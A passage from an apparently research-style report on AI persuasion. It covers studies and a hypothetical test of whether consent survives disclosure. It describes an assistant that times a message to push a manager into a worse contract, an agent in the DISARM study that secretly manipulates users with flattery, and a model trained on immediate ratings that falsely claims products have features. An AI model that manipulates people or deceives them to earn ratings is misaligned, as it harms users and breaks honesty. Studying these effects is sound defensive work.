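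The opposing view is that nobody can weigh so many claims. Reading the unrestricted AI's side of a typical conversation takes about eight minutes at 240 words a minute. The conversations lasted about fourteen minutes, which leaves about ten seconds per claim to think, check and reply. Someone who can't keep up may conclude that a case with so many points must be strong. But the number of points is poor evidence of a strong case, because a model can produce a long list for almost any position. In the 2025 experiments, models argued for hundreds of positions on both the left and the right.

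People in the 2026 experiments were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). True and false claims were equally associated with people feeling they had learned a lot, and about equally associated with persuasion. This agrees with the quiz experiment, in which Claude made people more willing to accept wrong answers as well as right ones.

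This last finding seems to me the strongest evidence against treating every persuasive fact as a reason. If false claims work as well as true ones, the listener's scrutiny isn't what decides which claims succeed. But people rely on unchecked facts all the time, which is sensible when the source is usually right. The problem may therefore lie more in the AI's inaccuracy and one-sidedness than in the number of its claims. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot show whether each claim adds to the effect, whether more claims simply raise the chance of a relevant one, or whether people take the number itself as a sign of a strong case.

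### A test that separates them

A researcher could settle much of this by varying the number of facts and the quality of the contract independently. The researcher would first compile a complete list of true facts about each contract, favourable and unfavourable. The assistant would then give each manager either 5 or 35 facts drawn at random from it. The random draw is essential because an assistant that picked the most favourable facts could make a bad contract look good without overloading anyone.

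If managers use the extra facts as reasons, they should get better at telling good contracts from bad ones. In the ideal case, where every fact is equally informative and independent of the others, discernment grows with the square root of the number of facts:

d′(n) = d′(5) × √(n/5).

Suppose managers with 5 facts approve 70% of good contracts and 30% of bad ones, which is a d′ of 1.05. With 35 facts, d′ should rise to 1.05 × √7, or 2.78, and managers with a neutral threshold would approve 92% of good contracts and 8% of bad ones.

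The formula also works in reverse. If the managers used all the facts in the short version, the number they effectively used in the long one is

k = 5 × (observed d′ / 1.05)².

An observed d′ of 1.5 would mean they used the equivalent of about 10 facts out of 35. Real facts overlap, so some shortfall is normal. But overlap could not explain a d′ of 0.9, which corresponds to fewer than 4 facts. A d′ that low would mean the additional facts had crowded out useful ones.

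Two further groups would help to explain a shortfall:

- Some managers get 5 relevant facts and 30 true but irrelevant ones, such as the year the supplier was founded. If they approve more contracts of both kinds than managers who get only the 5 relevant facts, they are treating the length of the list as a reason.
- Others get all 35 relevant facts with unlimited time and a search tool. If their discernment recovers, the pace was the problem, and a slower assistant could give the same facts without overloading anyone.

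### Laboratory and field

Critics object that none of this has shown up outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if these models are more persuasive than the best human experts, we should see the results, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can use them. He finds no evidence of such results, and his explanation is that AIs "can't make you listen". Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks the advantage probably does not extend to the real world, but stresses how hard it is to know.

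Getting voters' attention is a serious obstacle to persuading them with AI. Researchers paid people to take part in the experiments, and few voters will spend fourteen minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an AI and $100 with traditional campaigning. This saving is useful but would not transform elections.

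The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* notes that developers' transparency reports describe attempts to produce political content with AI at scale. This shows that people already use AI in real influence operations, but it doesn't show that the technology works.

A better reply is that we would not expect to see effects of a plausible size. Suppose a campaign gets 5% of voters to talk to its chatbot, and 2% of those change their vote. That would move the result by 0.1 percentage points, while a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against mass conversion by AI but weak evidence against small changes, which can still decide a close election.

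The attention argument is also weaker for the decisions that matter most here. A manager who uses an assistant every day is already listening and has to answer its request. People who ask a chatbot about their health or savings have sought it out. Laboratory studies may even understate the influence of an adviser people have trusted for months, since Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers. But real contracts involve more money than a £1 bonus, and managers can consult colleagues. King cautions that Google DeepMind's results may not predict behaviour outside the laboratory.

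An equal-merit experiment in ordinary use would provide better evidence than either side has now. A company could run one whenever two suppliers meet its criteria equally well. It would tell managers beforehand that it runs such tests, but not when. It could then use its normal purchasing records to calculate a flip rate for people doing their own jobs, with their usual time pressure and reasons to be careful.

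## Whether consent survives disclosure, delay and a second asking

A flip rate from a company's purchasing records would show how often the assistant determined the choice, but not whether the managers would stand by what they signed. One way to find out is to tell them how the assistant won their approval, let some time pass and ask again. The idea is borrowed from medical ethics, where a signature alone does not make a patient's consent valid.

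### What makes consent valid

So far, this report has used "consent" to mean any agreement that someone can record. Doctors need consent that is also valid, which according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* means that the patient is informed, agrees voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp describe informed consent as *autonomous authorisation*, in which the patient deliberately gives permission, understands what they are permitting and is not under someone else's control.

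Informing people doesn't guarantee that they understand. A consent form can list so many risks that nobody takes them in, and people in drug trials often overestimate how much the trial will help them, even after it has been explained. A manager may have the exit fee clause on the screen, but only asking about it would show whether they know how much it costs to leave.

Voluntariness is harder to test. The encyclopedia entry considers threats, offers so tempting that they cloud judgement, and cases in which people have no decent alternative. The Friday message is milder than any of these and closer to another of the entry's examples, in which a doctor puts the hopeful news at both the start and the end of a prognosis to make it sound more hopeful. Whether that invalidates consent is still an open question.

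The manager may also be entitled to know why the assistant wrote when it did. The law has three standards for what a doctor must disclose: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find relevant, or what this patient would find relevant. A reasonable manager would probably want to know that the assistant had waited until Friday evening because tired managers sign more. The requirements also become stricter as the stakes rise, so a company could sensibly accept a less careful approval for a box of envelopes than for a two-year contract.

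### The disclosure argument

Suppose that on Monday the company tells the manager that the assistant picked the late hour and the worse contract because both make approval more likely. The manager withdraws. It is tempting to conclude that the merits of the contract never won the approval:

1. The manager has learned how the assistant won the approval, but nothing new about the contract.
2. An approval that rested on the contract's merits would survive such news.
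3. The manager's approval did not survive it.
4. So the approval rested on the influence and not on the merits.

The first premise is often false, because learning about the method can also change what the manager believes about the contract. If the manager relied on the assistant's delivery figures, learning that the assistant had a hidden aim is a good reason to doubt them. It is then sensible to withdraw, even though approving may have been sensible given what the manager knew at the time. A researcher can reduce this problem by having an independent buyer confirm the facts for everyone, so that the disclosure concerns only the hour and the comparison.

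The second premise leaves out resentment. Psychologists use the term *reactance* for the resistance people feel when something threatens their freedom to choose. A manager may still think the contract is the best on offer but refuse to sign it because signing would reward the assistant's conduct. Another encyclopedia entry called *Informed Consent* lists deciding in favour of a plan and authorising it as separate elements of consent. Reactance can lead a manager to withdraw authorisation without changing that decision, so a researcher should ask managers how good they think the contract is as well as whether they will sign it.

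People can also dislike what an AI did and still keep the result. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then edit an AI's version until it reflected their opinion. The writers preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases. Readers who did not know which versions were the AI's thought those versions came from people with more extreme opinions. Most writers did not want this effect, and its average acceptability rating was 35 out of 100.

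The researchers then randomly assigned warnings to another 669 writers, for example that AI tends to make a person's political opinion seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's version or preferred it. But the warnings were general, and someone who had just read their own paragraph could reasonably think it was fine, so this result doesn't show that the writers would have accepted any distortion.

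People may also still approve of a decision after disclosure for reasons other than its merits. They tend to defend their choices, and an influence can become part of what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. People whose opinions have changed in this way could sincerely give the answer the assistant favoured when asked a second time.

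The argument is therefore inconclusive in any individual case, because a manager may withdraw out of doubt or resentment, or stand firm only to defend a choice. It is more useful for comparing groups, where a researcher can measure some of these other causes and subtract their effects.

### The reversal rate

The *reversal rate* is the share of the consent gained by influence that disappears when researchers ask again. Suppose 40% of managers approve a contract without any message and 65% approve just after the Friday message. A week later, after learning how the assistant won them over, 50% approve. The message raised approval by 25 points, and 15 of those points were later lost, so the reversal rate is 15/25, or 60%.

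This calculation assumes that approval without the message would still be 40% a week later. Opinions drift even when nobody tries to change them, as the repeated ratings of research ideas suggested, so the researcher should also ask an untreated group twice:

R = 1 − (T₂ − C₂) / (T₁ − C₁).

T₁ and T₂ are the approval rates just after the message and a week later in the group that received it. C₁ and C₂ are the rates in the untreated group at the same times. If approval in the untreated group rises from 40% to 44%, 6 of the 25 points remain and the reversal rate is 76%. If it falls to 36%, 14 points remain and the reversal rate is 44%.

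The researcher should also randomise disclosure and delay separately. Suppose the untreated group stays at 40%, and the message's remaining effect on approval is as follows:

| | Asked again the same evening | Asked again a week later |
|---|---|---|
| **No disclosure** | 25 points | 12 points |
| **Disclosure** | 18 points | 10 points |

A week's delay without disclosure reduces the effect from 25 points to 12, and adding disclosure reduces it only to 10. A researcher who tested only theDELAY and disclosure together would see the effect fall from 25 points to 10 and might credit the disclosure.

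If managers consented because it was late and they were tired, we would expect them to withdraw their consent when asked again after a rest. But they may also withdraw it because they have forgotten good reasons for agreeing. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of the AI's effect on political opinions disappeared within months, although the AI had argued largely with facts. Giving every manager the same one-page summary of the contract when asking again would reduce this problem.

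Being told about any attempt to persuade them may put some managers off. To allow for this reactance, the researcher can disclose an honest influence as well. The researcher could truthfully tell managers who received the Tuesday briefing that the company had designed it to win their approval and had included a price table because tables are persuasive. If the briefing also raised approval from 40% to 65%, and 60% still approve after the disclosure and the delay, its reversal rate is 20%. The gap between that rate and the Friday message's 60% reversal rate is better evidence against the Friday message than its reversal rate alone.

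Estimating a reversal rate precisely takes a large sample. If each of the four approval rates comes from 200 separate managers, the 95% confidence interval for a reversal rate of 60% runs from about 18% to 100%. With 1,000 managers for each rate, it runs from about 41% to 79%. The reversal rate also means little when the original effect was small, because the formula divides by that effect.

### Exposing tactics during a conversation

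Disclosure can also come while the influence is continuing. In the *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* experiment, 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a topic such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data. The agent, based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, secretly tried to lead all of them towards a harmful belief, using tactics such as flattery and appeals to authority.

The study gave 238 randomly chosen participants an additional interface, DISARM, that exposes these tactics. After the agent's third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag marked every reply that used a tactic. Clicking on a tagged reply highlighted the relevant phrase, named the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

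On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is 78% less. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

This effect is large, but it isn't a reversal rate, because the researchers recorded beliefs only before and after the conversation. The disclosures may have undone the effect of the first three replies or only prevented further movement. Some participants may also have reported less change because they didn't want to look as if a chatbot had fooled them.

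The experiment did include something closer to a second asking. At the end, everyone learned that the agent had used manipulative tactics and had a hidden aim, and was told what that aim was. Participants then rated its advice again, but not their belief. On a seven-point scale, willingness to act on the advice fell from 4.24 to 3.63 among those who had not had DISARM, and from 3.23 to 2.81 among those who had. People who learned of the manipulation only afterwards were therefore still 0.82 points more willing to follow the advice than people who had learned of it during the conversation. The two groups' information still differed somewhat, since only the DISARM users had seen the tactics pointed out phrase by phrase. Even so, the result suggests that late disclosure does not fully replace early disclosure.

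The experiment can't show whether DISARM improved people's judgement or made them suspicious of everything, because every agent in it was manipulative. Another group could talk to an honest agent whose replies were sometimes tagged by mistake. If those people rejected good advice, the interface would have made them more suspicious without improving their judgement.

Mistaken tags would be a problem outside the laboratory. DISARM took its tags from the agent's plan, in which the agent chose a tactic before writing each reply. When the researchers had a language model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with the two human annotators was barely better than chance, and the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

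Participants' messages to the agent were a poor guide to how much it influenced them. Even with the tags on the screen, about 40% of the messages contained no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. Someone reading only the transcripts could easily have concluded that the disclosures had little effect.

### Defaults that are openly announced

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues, in *Warning* (2015), tested whether defaults still work when people know about them. Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had preselected answers for five treatments, such as a feeding tube. Participants were randomly assigned answers that favoured either prolonging life or declining the treatments for the sake of comfort.

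Half the participants learned about the defaults before they began and half only after they had finished. They also learned that other people had received the opposite default, so they had no reason to take theirs as a recommendation. Everyone then filled in the form again with no option preselected.

| When people learned about the default | Chose comfort with a comfort default | Chose comfort with a prolong-life default | Gap (points) |
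|---|---|---|---|
| Afterwards: first form | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 |
| Afterwards: second form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 |
| Beforehand: first form | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 |
| Beforehand: second form | 53.8% | 45.4% | 8.4 |

Among people who learned about the default afterwards, the gap fell from 16.7 points to 11.0, a reversal rate of 34%. Those who knew from the start also answered twice, and their gap fell by only 1.1 points. Being asked again without a default therefore seems to explain only part of the reversal. These estimates are rough because, judging by the percentages, each group had little more than 100 people.

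Nearly all the reversal came from people whose default had been to prolong life. More than three quarters of participants in every group had said their overall goal was comfort, so this default conflicted with what most of them wanted. Some of them may have used the second form to correct the mismatch. But people who had known about the defaults all along also chose comfort slightly more often the second time, so part of the change may be drift.

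Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that defaults may not depend on deceiving people. More than half of the default's effect remained when it was announced beforehand, which supports their conclusion. If manipulation has to be hidden, the effect that remains after an announcement is not manipulation, but it could still be manipulation on Klenk's account, which does not require concealment.

It is unclear why so much consent survived the second asking. The default may have made people think of reasons for the answer it favoured, in which case some of the surviving consent rests on reasons, though which reasons they thought of depended on a coin flip. People may also have wanted to be consistent, or may not have bothered to think again. People who know that a default may have swayed them still don't know by how much, so they may be unable to correct for it.

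Later work suggests that announcing a default can also provoke resistance, known as reactance. In a conference poster, Chew (2023) reports that reactance statistically accounted for the effect of a disclosed default on whether people chose to learn how to record their wishes for future care. But Chew measured reactance rather than randomising it, so it may not be the cause of the effect.

### Ratings collected after the consequences

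A week gives someone time to reconsider a contract, but not to find out whether the supplier delivers on time. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that not knowing the outcome matters for training, because an evaluator who rates an assistant straight after a conversation is partly rating what they expect to happen next. The assistant can therefore earn a better rating either by giving better advice or by making the evaluator too optimistic.

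In one method, a language model simulates what the user does after the conversation and what results, and the evaluator sees this outcome before giving a rating. Even if the simulation is imperfect, the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating as long as its claims can't change the simulated facts.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on a shopping assistant. Only the assistant could see the products' features, and the customer wanted a particular one, such as a television with 8K resolution. The researchers scored each purchase like this:

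- 0 if the customer bought nothing
- −1 if the product lacked the feature
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

Someone who paid £1,000 when a suitable television cost £800 would score 0.8. When the researchers trained a small model, Llama-2-7b, on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average score fell below zero. In one case, the model told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When they trained it on ratings given in hindsight, both satisfaction and the score rose.

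A language model played both the customers and the raters in this training, so the results don't show how often real customers would fall for such claims. Liang and colleagues also ran an online study in which people made better purchases and were more satisfied when they used the assistant trained with hindsight feedback.

Hindsight ratings, however, measure how good the outcome was, not how the assistant won consent. Training on them removes the reward for pushing people into bad contracts, but an assistant could still get just as much reward by pushing them into good ones. Luck also affects the ratings, since a carefully chosen supplier can still have a warehouse fire.

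### Asking people, and recording their view beforehand

Asking people whether the assistant had influenced them would be much easier but unreliable. People often don't know, as suggested by the case of the analysts who repeated the agent's arguments without naming it. Once told about a tactic, people may also blame it for choices they would have made anyway.

Regret is no easier to interpret. When Sharma and colleagues searched Claude conversations for actions that users regretted, they told the grading model not to count remarks such as "I'm so stupid" unless the user connected the action to the AI's guidance. They also told it to ignore regret about factual errors and about choices the user blamed on a human adviser. These rules avoid many false alarms, but they exclude anyone who regrets a decision without realising that the AI influenced it.

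Recording people's views before the AI gives its own avoids relying on what they notice or remember. Some researchers have hoped that it would also protect people, because someone who has already formed an opinion should be more willing to reject bad advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, with 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The researchers said the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right 90% of the time in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and never in the fourth.

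Half of the participants, chosen at random, gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer before they listened. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is about −2 to 27 points in favour of seeing the AI's answer first, so judging first may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

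Having participants answer before they saw the AI's answer did give the researchers a baseline. The accuracy of these first answers showed no significant decline over the four blocks. Once the AI was often wrong, participants' revised answers became less accurate than their first ones, so its advice was turning right answers into wrong ones. The trial had no such baseline for participants who saw the AI's answer first.

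Asking people afterwards would have revealed much less. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

The AI still had some influence on the baseline, however. The physicians became less confident in their first answers as the trial went on, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians had begun to doubt themselves instead of the AI. A manager who works with an AI assistant every day could lose confidence in the same way, so a view recorded just before the assistant gives advice may still reflect its earlier advice.

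People also don't always follow the procedure. In another trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians consulted an AI either before or after forming their own opinion. Six did not follow the instructions in at least one case, and all six were in the group that was supposed to consult the AI second. Some gave the AI only the case, without their own answers.

Recording people's views beforehand can also show who withdraws their approval after a disclosure. Suppose 40 of 100 managers say they favour the contract before the assistant's Friday message. After the message, those 40 and another 25 approve. A week after the disclosure, 15 of the 65 have withdrawn. If all 15 are among the 25 whom the message won over, the reversal rate of 60% is accurate for that group. But if 6 of the 15 already favoured the contract, the disclosure has probably put those 6 off something they wanted anyway, and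 only 9 of the 25 approvals gained, or 36%, have been reversed.

Stating an opinion beforehand may make managers stick to it, which would shrink the effect of the message. The researcher can check this by asking only a random half of the managers for their view first. If the message raises approval by 25 points among managers who weren't asked first but by only 15 among those who were, asking first has reduced the message's effect.
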